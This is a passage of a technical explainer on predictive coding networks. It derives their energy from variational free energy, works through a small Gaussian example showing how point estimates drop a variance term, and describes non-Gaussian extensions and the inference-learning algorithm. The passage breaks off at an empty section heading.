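# Predictive coding as a local learning rule for neural networks

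## Generative models, credit assignment and the origins of predictive coding

Predictive coding is a method for training artificial neural networks that grew out of a neuroscience theory of the same name. These networks are stacks of layers of simple units. Each unit holds a number, called its activity, and weights on the connections between layers determine how the activities in one layer affect those in the next. Training means changing the weights until the network does something useful. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activities in the next layer, and the prediction error is the actual activity minus the predicted one. For each training example, the activities first settle into values that make these errors small, while the weights stay fixed. Then each weight changes slightly in the direction that reduces the error at the unit it feeds. A network trained this way is called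 a predictive coding network (PCN).

Most modern neural networks, including large language models, learn by backpropagation. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (Innocenti, 2025) describes backpropagation as energy-inefficient and unlikely to occur in the brain. The thesis places predictive coding among brain-inspired alternatives that update weights using only interactions between neighbouring neurons.

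### Inferring causes and learning weights

A generative model is a probability model of how hidden causes, called latent variables, produce observed data. *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) gives a minimal example, in which an animal with a single light receptor has to estimate the size $v$ of a piece of food from the light intensity $u$. Reflected light grows with area, so the average reading is $v^2$, and the receptor adds noise with variance 1. This defines the likelihood $p(u|v)$. The prior $p(v)$ comes from the animal's past experience, in which sizes vary around 3, also with variance 1. The prior and likelihood together make up the whole generative model.

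Suppose the receptor reads 2. On its own that reading points to a size of about 1.4, the square root of 2, while experience points to 3. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

$$p(v|u) = \frac{p(v)\,p(u|v)}{p(u)}, \qquad p(u) = \int p(v)\,p(u|v)\,dv .$$

The integral is the trouble. A computer can evaluate it for one unknown, but the cost climbs quickly as the unknowns multiply, and it is hard to see how a simple neural circuit would compute it at all. Bogacz therefore gives up on the full distribution and looks for the single most probable size, $\phi$. The estimate starts at 3 and then moves at the rate

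$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = (3 - \phi) + (2 - \phi^2)\cdot 2\phi .$$

The first term pulls the estimate towards the prior expectation, and the second pulls it towards a size that would explain the light. They cancel when the estimate is about 1.6. Each bracket is a prediction error, up to its sign, so this calculation already contains most of the components of predictive coding.

Finding $\phi$ for one reading is inference. Learning changes the model itself. Over many meals, the animal can revise the typical size of 3 or its estimate of the receptor's noise. The neuroscientist Karl Friston makes the same distinction in *A theory of cortical responses* (2005), where causes differ from one input to the next, while the parameters that relate causes to inputs are fixed quantities that the brain has to learn.

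In a PCN, the activities of the free units represent the latent variables, and the weights are the parameters. For images, *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (Jiang and Rao, 2021) describes the weights as a set of parts, such as edges, that the model can combine into a picture. The activities represent how much of each part a particular picture contains. The model infers new activities for each picture but keeps the same set of weights, which it adjusts as it learns from all the pictures.

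The generative process cannot always be run in reverse. In Friston's example, one object stands in front of another, and no processing of the image alone will recover the hidden part. Inferring that part requires prior expectations, which a hierarchy provides because each layer's prediction acts as a prior on the next.

Inference and learning also depend on each other, because estimating the causes requires a model and improving the model requires an estimate of the causes. Expectation maximisation, a standard statistical method for such problems, alternates between the two. *Predictive Coding Networks and Inference Learning* (van Zwol, Jefferson and van den Broek, 2024) treats this alternation as the essence of predictive coding. *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning* (Stenlund, 2025) describes the total squared error, for given weights, as a landscape over all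 possible activities. Inference moves downhill in this landscape, and learning then reshapes it so that the point just reached is slightly lower.

### Credit assignment and backpropagation

When a neural network gives an image the wrong label, some of the weights responsible may be many layers before the output. Training the network requires a way to work out how much each weight contributed to the error, a task known as the credit assignment problem.

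Backpropagation solves it with the chain rule of calculus. Number the layers from 0 to $L$, and write $x_l$ for the activities of layer $l$, $W_l$ for the weights from layer $l-1$ to layer $l$, and $f$ for a fixed, usually nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately. The forward pass starts with the input at $x_0$ and computes each layer from the one before:

$$x_l = f(W_l x_{l-1}), \qquad l = 1, \dots, L .$$

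A loss function, for instance $\tfrac{1}{2}\|y - x_L\|^2$, measures how far the output lies from the target $y$. The backward pass then computes, for every layer, the derivative $\delta_l$ of the loss with respect to that layer's activities:

$$\delta_L = x_L - y, \qquad \delta_l = W_{l+1}^{\top}\big[f'(W_{l+1}x_l)\odot \delta_{l+1}\big] \quad \text{for } l < L .$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication element by element, and the transpose $W^{\top}$ applies the same weights in the reverse direction. A hidden unit gets a large $\delta$ if it connects strongly to units that themselves have large ones. Each weight matrix then changes by

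$$\Delta W_l = -\alpha\,\big[f'(W_l x_{l-1})\odot\delta_l\big]\,x_{l-1}^{\top},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a small step size. One sweep forward and one sweep back yield the exact derivative for every weight in the network, which is a large part of why backpropagation is so hard to displace.

The last formula multiplies $\delta_l$, a term at the receiving unit, by the activity of the sending unit. It is not local, because $\delta_l$ depends on the weights and activities of every layer between $l$ and the output. *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2017) calls the resulting weight change a "complex global function" of neurons that the synapse does not connect. Biological synapses are usually thought to respond only to the two neurons they join, and perhaps to a broadcast chemical signal.

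In backpropagation, an early layer cannot update until the backward pass has gone through all the later ones, so the layers cannot update in parallel. The computer also has to store the results of the forward pass until the backward pass needs them, which, according to Innocenti, takes more memory and energy.

The term "non-local" needs care, because *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* points out that if feedback connections carry the derivatives upstream, each update uses only what has arrived at its own layer. This requires feedback weights that mirror the forward weights, which biologists also find implausible, though standard predictive coding requires them too. Any solution to credit assignment has to send information through the network, so the complaint against backpropagation is mainly that it does this in a separate backward phase, in strict order,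 before anything can be learned.

### From a model of the retina to a training algorithm

The idea that perception is a kind of inference goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century. The phrase "predictive coding" came later and, as Jiang and Rao explain, at first referred more narrowly to an efficient code in which a cell in the retina sends the difference between the local light intensity and a prediction computed from the surroundings. The code is efficient because neighbouring points in natural scenes tend to be alike. Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs proposed this account of the retina in 1982.

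According to *Predictive Coding* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2022), David Mumford extended predictive coding to the whole cortex in 1992. In his theory, feedback connections carry templates down to lower areas, and only what the templates fail to match goes back up. But Mumford ran no simulations, and the proposal had limited influence at first.

In 1999, Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a small hierarchical network on the principles of predictive coding and trained it on natural images. It reproduced some otherwise puzzling responses of neurons in the visual cortex, but the network's construction matters more for the later history than the neuroscience. Rao and Ballard derived the rules for changing both the activities and the weights by gradient descent on one function, a sum of squared prediction errors and some penalty terms. The network could therefore learn from the prediction error,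 which Mumford had called the residue.

Friston's 2005 paper explained what that function means by deriving predictive coding from the minimisation of variational free energy, an upper bound on the negative log probability of the data. Reducing it makes the observed input less surprising under the model. The paper also treats the variances of the errors as learnable, so that reliable errors can count for more than noisy ones. This made the model somewhat more complicated. In his tutorial, Bogacz notes that Rao and Ballard's network fully satisfied the requirement that neurons and synapses use only local information, whereas Friston's extension did not quite, and he proposes modifications to fix this.

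All of this work used unlabelled data. Whittington and Bogacz turned the scheme into a supervised learning algorithm by fixing the activities at one end of the network to the input and those at the other end to the correct output. Readers used to sensory models found this arrangement odd, because the input was now where those models put the most abstract causes. They motivated it with the example of a child learning the sounds of letters. The modelled part of the brain runs from association areas, which already hold a processed version of the letter's shape, to the auditory cortex, which receives the sound.

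This allowed a direct comparison with ordinary networks. When only the input is fixed, the PCN settles to exactly the activities that a forward pass would compute. When the output is fixed too, the errors in the hidden layers settle to values that obey a recursion of the same form as the one for $\delta_l$, and under certain conditions the weight changes approach those of backpropagation. No separate backward pass is needed, because the output error spreads through the network as the activities settle. According to van Zwol and colleagues, machine learning researchers had mostly overlooked predictive coding until these results set off a surge of interest.

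### Three claims that share a name

Because of this history, "predictive coding" now refers to several different things. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), a thesis on the visual system, argues that the term is interpreted in different ways and that many predictive coding models are not specific enough to confirm or refute.

One claim is that feedback connections in the cortex carry predictions, feedforward connections carry errors, and the brain as a whole works to reduce those errors. Neuroscientists test this claim with recordings from animals and people.

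Another claim, a mathematical one, is that the activity updates carry out approximate Bayesian inference in a stated generative model, and that the weight updates improve the same model. One can assess this without recordings, by checking the derivation and how good the approximation is. Van Zwol and colleagues caution that practical PCNs keep a single best estimate of each latent variable and discard the uncertainty around it, so they count as variational inference only "in the most limited sense".

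The remaining claim is an engineering one, that the procedure trains useful networks with local updates and an acceptable amount of computation. Benchmark results are the evidence for or against it. A PCN could train well on a chip even if the cortex does not use predictive coding, and confirming the cortical theory would not make the algorithm faster. Predictive coding as a learning rule depends only on the inference scheme and the training procedure.

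Other systems use the name predictive coding but not its learning rule. PredNet and contrastive predictive coding, for example, have designs inspired by the theory but learn by backpropagation.

### One network, two uses

Clamping a layer means fixing its activities to given values, such as the pixels of an image or the code for a label. The other layers stay free, and inference finds their activities. The choice of clamped layers is all that separates generative from supervised training:

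```
predictions run  →        errors run  ←

                      layer 0             layers 1 to L-1    layer L

generative training   free (causes)   →   free           →   clamped (image)

supervised training   clamped (image) →   free           →   clamped (label)

supervised testing    clamped (image) →   free           →   free (predicted label)
```

In generative training, no other layer predicts layer 0, although a prior may constrain it. To produce a new image from a trained generative network, one samples layer 0 from that prior and propagates the predictions to layer $L$. One can also clamp only part of a layer, such as the visible half of a damaged picture, and let inference fill in the rest.

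Papers number the layers in different directions, which causes confusion. Work in the neuroscience tradition usually puts the data at layer 0, with predictions running from higher-numbered layers to lower ones. Whittington and Bogacz number the output layer 0 even in the supervised case. Recent machine learning papers tend to number the layers from input to output. *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (2026) clamps layer 0 to the input and layer $L$ to the target. *A Control-Theoretic Approximation to Predictive Coding Dynamics* (2026) uses the same direction because deep learning readers know it, but notes that much of the literature does the opposite. As a result, "forward" can mean either the direction of the predictions or the direction away from the data.

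The equations transfer between the two uses more easily than the trained weights do. In principle, a network trained to label images could also generate them if one clamped the label, freed the image layer and ran inference. *Making Predictive Coding Networks Generative* (2019) reports that this typically produces nonsense that looks nothing like the training data, and that keeping the weights and activities small is a remedy. According to van Zwol and colleagues, networks in practice perform no better in the reverse direction than in the direction of their predictions, so researchers generally choose the direction to suit the task before training.

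## From variational free energy to a sum of squared prediction errors

One could minimise a sum of squared prediction errors without any probability theory, because good predictions have small errors, but the probabilistic derivation gives a reason for each term in the sum and shows which terms researchers drop. One of the dropped terms is the remaining uncertainty about the latent variables, and leaving it out changes the weights that a network learns.

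### A bound on the log evidence

Let $y$ stand for the observed data and $z$ for all the latent variables together. A good generative model gives high probability to data that actually occur, so learning should raise the log evidence

$$\ln p(y) = \ln \int p(y,z)\,dz .$$

*The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) calls the negative log evidence, $-\ln p(y)$, the surprisal, to distinguish it from the feeling of surprise. As in the food example, the difficulty is the integral over $z$ needed to compute $p(y)$. With many latent variables, it makes the exact posterior $p(z|y) = p(y,z)/p(y)$ intractable.

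Variational inference replaces the exact posterior with an approximate posterior $q(z)$ from some simple family. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two are:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z)\,\|\,p(z|y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln q(z) - \ln p(z|y)\big].$$

$\mathbb{E}_q$ means the average over values of $z$ drawn from $q$. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. It still contains the unknown posterior, so the next step substitutes Bayes' theorem:

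$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z)\,\|\,p(z|y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_q[\ln q(z)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(y,z)] + \ln p(y).$$

The last term comes out of the average because it does not depend on $z$. The other two involve only $q$ and the joint distribution $p(y,z)$, both of which the modeller has written down. Together they make up the variational free energy:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln q(z) - \ln p(y,z)\big] = -\ln p(y) + \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z)\,\|\,p(z|y)\big] \;\ge\; -\ln p(y).$$

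When the model is fixed, changing $q$ lowers $F$ only if it brings $q$ closer to the exact posterior. Changing the model can lower $F$ by making the data more probable or by moving the exact posterior closer to $q$. A crude choice of $q$ therefore biases learning towards models whose exact posteriors it approximates better.

Some derivations instead present $F$ as an upper bound on the divergence itself. Millidge and colleagues do so on the grounds that $\ln p(y)$ cannot be positive. Casnici, Frenkel and Dauwels (2025) point out in *Bio-Inspired Artificial Neural Networks based on Predictive Coding* that this fails for continuous data, because a probability density can exceed 1. For example, a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 has a peak of about 4. The bound on $-\ln p(y)$ still holds in such cases, since it only needs the divergence to be non-negative.

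The free energy splits into two parts:

$$F = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[-\ln p(y,z)\big]}_{\text{expected energy}} \;-\; \underbrace{H[q]}_{\text{entropy}}, \qquad H[q] = -\mathbb{E}_q[\ln q(z)].$$

The names come from the resemblance to Helmholtz's free energy in physics. The expected energy is high when $q$ puts weight on latent values that are improbable under the model. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) explains that the entropy term favours broader posteriors. Without it, the best $q$ would put all its weight on the most probable $z$, as standard predictive coding does.

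### Gaussian layers and precision

The squares come from the choice of model. In a PCN, each layer depends only on the layer before it, and the activities scatter around their predicted values with Gaussian noise:

$$p(x_0,\dots,x_L) = p(x_0)\prod_{l=1}^{L}\mathcal{N}(x_l;\,\mu_l,\,\Sigma_l), \qquad \mu_l = f(W_l x_{l-1}).$$

In generative use, $x_L$ is the data $y$ and the earlier layers make up $z$. Suppose that the noise is independent across units, so that $\Sigma_l$ is diagonal, and let unit $i$ of layer $l$ have variance $\sigma_{l,i}^2$. The negative log of one unit's Gaussian density is

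$$\frac{(x_{l,i}-\mu_{l,i})^2}{2\sigma_{l,i}^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\sigma_{l,i}^2 + \frac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi .$$

The logarithm turns the product over layers into a sum. With $\epsilon_l = x_l - \mu_l$ for the prediction errors, the whole network has

$$-\ln p(x_0,\dots,x_L) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{l}\sum_i\left[\frac{\epsilon_{l,i}^2}{\sigma_{l,i}^2} + \ln\sigma_{l,i}^2\right] + \text{const}.$$

The sum starts at layer 0 if that layer is free and has a Gaussian prior with mean $\mu_0$. If layer 0 is clamped to an input, the sum starts at layer 1, and every probability is conditional on the input.

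The factor $1/\sigma_{l,i}^2$ is the precision of the error. An error from a unit with variance 4 counts a quarter as much as an equal error from a unit with variance 1. *Collective behavior from surprise minimization* (2023) explains that if the model attributes more variance to the senses than to the hidden state, sensory data are relatively unreliable and shift the estimate less. Precision also scales the weight updates, and some researchers use it to rebalance the errors between the layers of deep networks.

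The log-variance terms matter when the variances are learned. Without them, a network could shrink every weighted error toward zero by increasing the variances without limit. The log terms penalize large variances, so for given errors the best value of each variance is the average of $\epsilon_{l,i}^2$ over the data.

Most machine learning work skips this and fixes every variance at 1. *Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen-Pollack Feedback Alignment* (2026) does so and cites several earlier papers that did the same. The log variances are then zero, and apart from constants the only thing left is the energy

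$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{l}\|\epsilon_l\|^2 .$$

Jiang and Rao derive the same kind of sum without an approximate posterior. They look only for the most probable activities, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, as Bogacz did for the size of the food. This justifies the activities, but it does not justify using the same sum to train the weights, because the log evidence averages over all values of $z$ and the MAP estimate uses only one.

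### An example with an exact answer

A network with one latent unit shows how much this matters. The input $x = 1$ predicts a latent variable $z$ with weight $w_1 = 1$, and $z$ predicts the observation $y = 4$ with weight $w_2 = 2$. There is no nonlinearity, and both variances are 1:

$$z \sim \mathcal{N}(w_1 x,\,1), \qquad y \sim \mathcal{N}(w_2 z,\,1).$$

The input predicts $z = 1$, while the observation on its own would suggest $z = 2$. Precisions add, so the posterior precision is $1 + w_2^2 = 5$ and the posterior variance is 0.2. The posterior mean weights the two sources of information accordingly:

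$$m = \frac{w_1x + w_2y}{1+w_2^2} = \frac{1 + 8}{5} = 1.8 .$$

A PCN finds the same value by minimising the energy. At $z = 1.8$ the latent unit's error is $1.8 - 1 = 0.8$, and the output error is $4 - 3.6 = 0.4$. The minimised energy is therefore

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8^2 + 0.4^2) = 0.4 .$$

The exact likelihood is also easy to work out here. Averaged over $z$, the model predicts that $y$ has mean 2 and variance $1 + w_2^2 = 5$, so

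$$-\ln p(y|x) = \frac{(4-2)^2}{2\cdot 5} + \frac{1}{2}\ln 5 + \frac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi = 0.4 + 0.80 + 0.92 = 2.12 .$$

The squared-error part equals the minimised energy. The constant $\tfrac12\ln 2\pi$ can be ignored, but the term $\tfrac12 \ln 5$ matters because the 5 is the value of $1 + w_2^2$, which changes with $w_2$.

### Point estimates, Gaussians and the Laplace approximation

The choice of $q$ determines whether that term remains. The simplest choice is a point estimate, represented by a Dirac delta, which puts all the probability on one value $m$. The expected energy is then the energy at $m$.

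Millidge and colleagues set the entropy to zero, but the entropy of a Gaussian with variance $v$ is $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e v)$, which goes to minus infinity as $v$ shrinks to zero. The free energy of a point estimate is therefore infinite, which makes it a valid but useless upper bound on $-\ln p(y)$. In practice researchers drop the infinite term as a constant, and the remaining term, $-\ln p(y,m)$, is not in general a bound on $-\ln p(y)$.

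In the example, $-\ln p(y,m|x)$ with all its constants is $0.4 + \ln 2\pi = 2.24$, which is above the exact value of 2.12. But it exceeds the exact value by $\tfrac12\ln 2\pi - \tfrac12\ln(1+w_2^2)$, which is negative when $w_2$ is greater than about 2.3, so it is not always an upper bound. Without the constants, the energy is 0.4, which is below the exact value even in this example.

A Gaussian with a fixed variance $v$ avoids the infinity. Its entropy is a finite constant, but the expected energy gains a term, because values of $z$ on either side of the mean fit worse than the mean does:

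$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[-\ln p(y,z|x)\big] = -\ln p(y,m|x) + \tfrac{1}{2}v\,(1 + w_2^2).$$

Keeping this term makes $F$ a true bound for any $v$. The bound is exact at $v = 0.2$ but loose at $v = 1$, where it gives 3.32. Researchers often argue instead that $q$ is narrow enough to replace with its mean. *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2022) uses tightly peaked Gaussians to eliminate the expectation this way. The extra term then disappears, so $F$ is no longer guaranteed to be a bound, and the objective is the same as for a point estimate.

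The full Laplace approximation also fits the variance. It replaces $-\ln p(y,z)$ near its minimum with a quadratic. Write $C$ for the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) at $m$, $V$ for the covariance of $q$, and $N$ for the number of latent units. First-order terms average to zero, because $z - m$ does, so

$$F \approx -\ln p(y,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}(CV) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det(2\pi e V).$$

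Setting the derivative with respect to $V$ to zero gives $V = C^{-1}$. The posterior is narrow where the energy curves steeply. Substituting this back leaves

$$F \approx -\ln p(y,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det C - \tfrac{N}{2}\ln 2\pi .$$

In the example $C = 1 + w_2^2 = 5$, and the formula gives $2.24 + 0.80 - 0.92 = 2.12$. This is the exact value of $-\ln p(y)$ because the log density of a linear Gaussian model is quadratic. In a nonlinear network the quadratic is only an approximation, and the result can be higher or lower than $-\ln p(y)$.

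The table compares the options in the example. Its last column gives the downhill gradient for $w_2$, which is the direction and size of the weight change before multiplying by the learning rate.

| Approximate posterior | What it leaves out | Upper bound on $-\ln p(y)$? | Gradient for $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | Spread of $z$, infinite entropy | Not once the entropy is gone | 0.72 |
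| Gaussian, fixed $v$, full average | Nothing, but $v$ may be wrong | Yes | $0.72 - 2v$ |
| Gaussian, fixed $v$, energy at the mean only | Spread of $z$ | Not guaranteed | 0.72 |
| Full Laplace | Derivatives of the energy beyond the second | Exact here, not guaranteed in nonlinear networks | 0.32 |

Many papers use the name "Laplace approximation" loosely, dropping the log determinant and so minimising the point-estimate objective. *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (2020) gives the usual reason, that the best variance has a closed-form solution, so one can leave it out of the optimisation and treat the terms that contain it as constant with respect to the variational parameters. This is right for the activities of a linear network, because $C$ does not depend on them. In a nonlinear network $C$ depends on the activities, so inference in *Collective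 behavior from surprise minimization* descends the log determinant along with the energy. $C$ depends on the weights in both kinds of network.

Millidge and colleagues call the point-estimate and Laplace derivations essentially identical because both lead to the same updates. In *Curvature-Sensitive Predictive Coding with Approximate Laplace Monte Carlo*, Zahid, Guo and colleagues (2023) accept that the inference procedure stays the same but argue that the consequences for learning are "non-trivial", and the example supports their argument.

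There are practical reasons to drop the term anyway. The full Hessian has $N^2$ entries, and the gradient of its log determinant depends on its inverse, which mixes information from all the layers. Keeping the term would therefore lose the locality that makes predictive coding attractive. The Hessian can also fail to define a posterior. Zahid and colleagues found that, early in training, up to 90% of the samples in a batch had a Hessian with negative eigenvalues, which would mean negative variances.

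### Why the missing variance makes weights grow

The numbers in the table's last column come from one product, the output error times the latent activity. The point-estimate rule evaluates it at the mean:

$$(y - w_2 m)\,m = 0.4 \times 1.8 = 0.72 .$$

Exact maximum likelihood averages the same product over the posterior. Since $\mathbb{E}[z^2] = m^2 + v$, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - w_2 z)\,z\big] = y\,m - w_2(m^2 + v) = 0.72 - w_2v = 0.72 - 0.4 = 0.32 .$$

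Both rules increase $w_2$, but the point-estimate rule increases it more than twice as fast. The difference is the posterior variance times the weight, which acts as weight decay in the exact rule. This decay weakens as the data reduce uncertainty about the latent variable. In a deeper network, the exact gradient for weights between two hidden layers also contains the posterior covariance between those layers, which a point estimate also sets to zero.

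To see where the extra growth leads, take the energy after inference has converged and treat it as a function of the weights alone. This is the equilibrated energy, and in the example it is

$$E^*(w_1,w_2) = \frac{(y - w_1w_2x)^2}{2\,(1 + w_2^2)} .$$

A larger $w_2$ can reduce the energy by bringing the prediction $w_1w_2x$ closer to $y$, which is real learning. It can also reduce the energy by increasing the denominator, which is the variance that the model assigns to $y$. When $w_2$ is large, a small shift in $z$ is enough to explain almost any observation, and small shifts add little energy. The exact negative log-likelihood penalizes this flexibility with the term $\tfrac12\ln(1+w_2^2)$, which the energy lacks. The penalty arises because a model that spreads probability over a wider range of outcomes gives each one a lower probability.

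If $x$ and $w_1$ stay fixed and $y = 4$ is the only observation, repeated point-estimate updates move $w_2$ to 4, where the error is zero. Exact maximum likelihood instead gives $w_2$ a value of about 2.43.

With many observations and a trainable $w_1$, minimizing the point-estimate energy makes $w_2$ grow without limit. Suppose the observations vary around their mean with variance $s^2$, and $w_1$ shrinks as $w_2$ grows, so that the predicted mean stays correct. The average equilibrated energy is then $s^2/\big(2(1+w_2^2)\big)$, which falls towards zero as $w_2$ goes to infinity, whatever the data. The exact objective adds $\tfrac12\ln(1+w_2^2)$ and is smallest when the model's variance, $1 + w_2^2$, equals the data's variance, $s^2$. For data with variance 5, the correct value is therefore $w_2 = 2$.

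In practice, training stops before the weights can grow indefinitely, and many networks penalize large weights. Jiang and Rao derive such a penalty from a Gaussian prior on the weights. This penalty stops the growth, but its strength is a constant that someone has to choose, whereas the missing term adjusts automatically to the uncertainty about each latent variable.

The same omission affects learned variances. In the example, the point-estimate rule would set the output variance to the squared error, 0.16. The corresponding step of expectation maximisation adds the contribution of the latent variable's uncertainty, $w_2^2 v = 0.8$, giving 0.96.

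The problem is worse for a hidden unit. If its activity equals its prediction, its error is zero, and $\tfrac12\ln\sigma^2$ can fall without limit as the variance shrinks, so the objective has no minimum. Zahid and colleagues constrained learned variances to between 0.001 and 2 in their experiments, which prevents this collapse.

They also suggest that the missing term could explain why inference becomes harder to keep stable as training goes on. This term, the log determinant, measures how sharply the energy curves around its minimum, and nothing in the standard objective discourages sharp curvature. Gradient descent diverges when its steps are too large for the curvature.

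The bias is most harmful when a network generates data, because the samples depend on how much spread the model has learned. Some methods restore the posterior variance by sampling the latent variables during learning.

### Beyond Gaussian distributions

The easiest Gaussian assumption to change is the prior on the activities. Jiang and Rao treat sparse coding, a well-known model of the visual cortex, as a special case of predictive coding with a heavy-tailed prior such as the Laplace distribution (unrelated to the Laplace approximation). This prior keeps most activities at or near zero. When trained on patches of natural images, the model learns localised, oriented edge detectors, whereas a Gaussian prior produces more global features. The prediction errors are still squared because the noise around the predictions is still Gaussian.

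That noise becomes a problem in modern architectures. A softmax function, for example, turns a layer's values into positive numbers that sum to 1, and independent Gaussian noise would immediately break the sum. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, use softmax inside their attention layers as well as at the output. Pinchetti, Salvatori and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Coding beyond Gaussian Distributions*, therefore replace the squared error with a KL divergence. They treat the activities $\phi_l$ of a layer as the parameters of one distribution, $\mathcal{X}_l(\phi_l)$, and the prediction $\mu_l$ as the parameters of another, $\hat{\mathcal{X}}_l(\mu_l)$:

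$$F_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{l}\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathcal{X}_l(\phi_l)\,\|\,\hat{\mathcal{X}}_l(\mu_l)\big].$$

For Gaussians with unit variance, each layer contributes $\tfrac12\|\epsilon_l\|^2$, so ordinary predictive coding is a special case. A softmax layer, whose activities are probabilities, contributes $\sum_i \phi_{l,i}\ln(\phi_{l,i}/\mu_{l,i})$.

Pinchetti and colleagues first compared the two energies on image classification. When all layers are Gaussian, the two methods are the same algorithm. With a softmax output, networks trained with the standard energy learned reasonably well but did clearly worse than those trained with backpropagation, while the KL version matched backpropagation. When a hidden layer also used a softmax, a design nobody uses in practice, the standard version did poorly and the KL version came close to backpropagation.

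They then trained a small transformer with one block and one attention head on 200,000 text samples. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. Averaged over ten runs, perplexity was 162.64 with backpropagation, 175.90 with the KL version and 590.08 with standard predictive coding. These models are tiny, so the results are weak evidence about large ones. But the gap between the two forms of predictive coding is big enough to suggest that the Gaussian assumption caused most of the standard method's poor performance on this task.

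The new energy still leaves out the variance. A full variational treatment with independent layers would average each divergence over the uncertainty in the preceding layer. Pinchetti and colleagues instead compute the prediction directly from that layer's parameters, so in the $x$–$z$–$y$ example, with unit-variance Gaussians, the gradient for $w_2$ is still 0.72. The exception is their variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few latent variables and reconstructs them. They learned the variance of its central layer and sampled from it, and the results were about as good as with backpropagation.

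Their energy prevents learned variances from collapsing. If the activities keep unit variance and the predicted variance is learnable, the numerator contains $\epsilon^2 + 1$ where the standard energy has $\epsilon^2$, so the variance that minimizes the energy is at least 1.

Kataoka and Doya (2026), in *Extended predictive coding framework as variational free-energy minimisation under exponential-family assumption*, go about it differently. They keep the average over the posterior and change the distributions of the latent variables. The exponential family includes the Gaussian, Bernoulli and Poisson distributions, among others, and its members have the form

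$$p(z;\eta) = h(z)\exp\big[\eta^{\top}T(z) - A(\eta)\big].$$

Here $\eta$ holds the adjustable parameters, $T(z)$ is the function of $z$ that they multiply, $h(z)$ is a fixed factor, and $A(\eta)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The first derivative of $A$ is the mean of $T(z)$, and the second is its covariance.

Kataoka and Doya interpret $\eta$ as a neuron's internal state and the mean as its firing rate. The choice of distribution then determines the activation function, which is a sigmoid for a Bernoulli unit (one that either fires or does not), an exponential for a Poisson unit, and linear for a Gaussian unit. Firing rates can now be negative only if the distribution allows it, and different neurons in one layer can have different response curves.

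In the natural-gradient version of their scheme, which corrects for the curved relation between $\eta$ and the mean, inference follows

$$\tau\,\frac{d\eta_q}{dt} = -\eta_q + \eta_p + W^{\top}\bar\epsilon ,$$

where $\eta_q$ and $\eta_p$ are the parameters of the approximate posterior and the prior, $\bar\epsilon$ is the average prediction error that $W$ produces in the layer it predicts, and $\tau$ sets the speed. This has the usual predictive coding form, a pull towards the prior plus an error signal sent back through the transposed weights. The learning rule is

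$$\Delta W \propto \bar\epsilon\,m^{\top} - G_\phi\,W\,G_q ,$$

with $m$ for the posterior mean, $G_q$ for the posterior covariance and $G_\phi$ for the covariance of the noise around the prediction. The second term is the decay that the point estimate leaves out. With the example's numbers, the rule gives $0.4 \times 1.8 - 1 \times 2 \times 0.2 = 0.32$, the maximum likelihood value.

The inference equation is an approximation because it neglects the posterior's third cumulant, which measures skewness. This cumulant is small for Bernoulli units, but for Poisson units it is as large as the mean and grows exponentially with $\eta$, so Kataoka and Doya do not guarantee that the free energy falls in every case. They expect the decay term to help by keeping the weights small. In their simulation, a two-layer network of 512 and 256 Bernoulli units received sequences of handwritten digits, and its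 free energy dropped quickly after most changes of digit. This result is encouraging, but it comes from units for which the neglected cumulant is small.

They also kept the noise around each prediction Gaussian, which their result requires. With other noise distributions, the exact gradient contains an average of a nonlinear function of the whole layer's activity, and the error feedback no longer reduces to $W^{\top}\bar\epsilon$. Each neuron would need access to the activity of all the others in its layer and the weights of their connections. Pinchetti and colleagues can use non-Gaussian predictions because they skip the average over the posterior, but they guarantee locality only between layers, since within a layer it depends on the distribution.

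## The algorithm: settle the activities, then change the weights

With unit-variance Gaussian layers, training a PCN means reducing a single energy,

$$E = \tfrac12\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|\epsilon_l\|^2, \qquad \epsilon_l = x_l - f(W_l x_{l-1}).$$

Van Zwol and colleagues call the training procedure inference learning. In the supervised case it goes as follows.

1. Take an example and clamp both ends of the network, setting $x_0$ to the input and $x_L$ to the label.
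2. Initialise the hidden layers with a forward pass, $x_l = f(W_l x_{l-1})$ for $l = 1, \dots, L-1$.
3. Compute every layer's prediction and prediction error from the current activities.
4. Move all the hidden activities a small step downhill on $E$, with the weights fixed.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the activities stop changing, or for a fixed number of steps.
6. Recompute the errors and move all the weights one small step downhill on $E$, with the activities fixed.
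7. Take the next example and return to step 1 with the new weights.

Step 2, feedforward initialisation, makes every hidden error zero, so the only error left is the one an ordinary network would make at its output. Stenlund starts from small random values instead. Generative training without an input has nothing to start a forward pass from, so layer 0 has to begin at a random value or at the mean of its prior.

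Stenlund also computes all the errors before changing any activity, so every layer updates from the same state of the network. Most training uses small batches of examples. Each example has its own activities, so the whole batch can settle in parallel, and the weights then change according to the average gradient. According to Innocenti, researchers often use Adam for this weight update, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

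### Deriving the two updates

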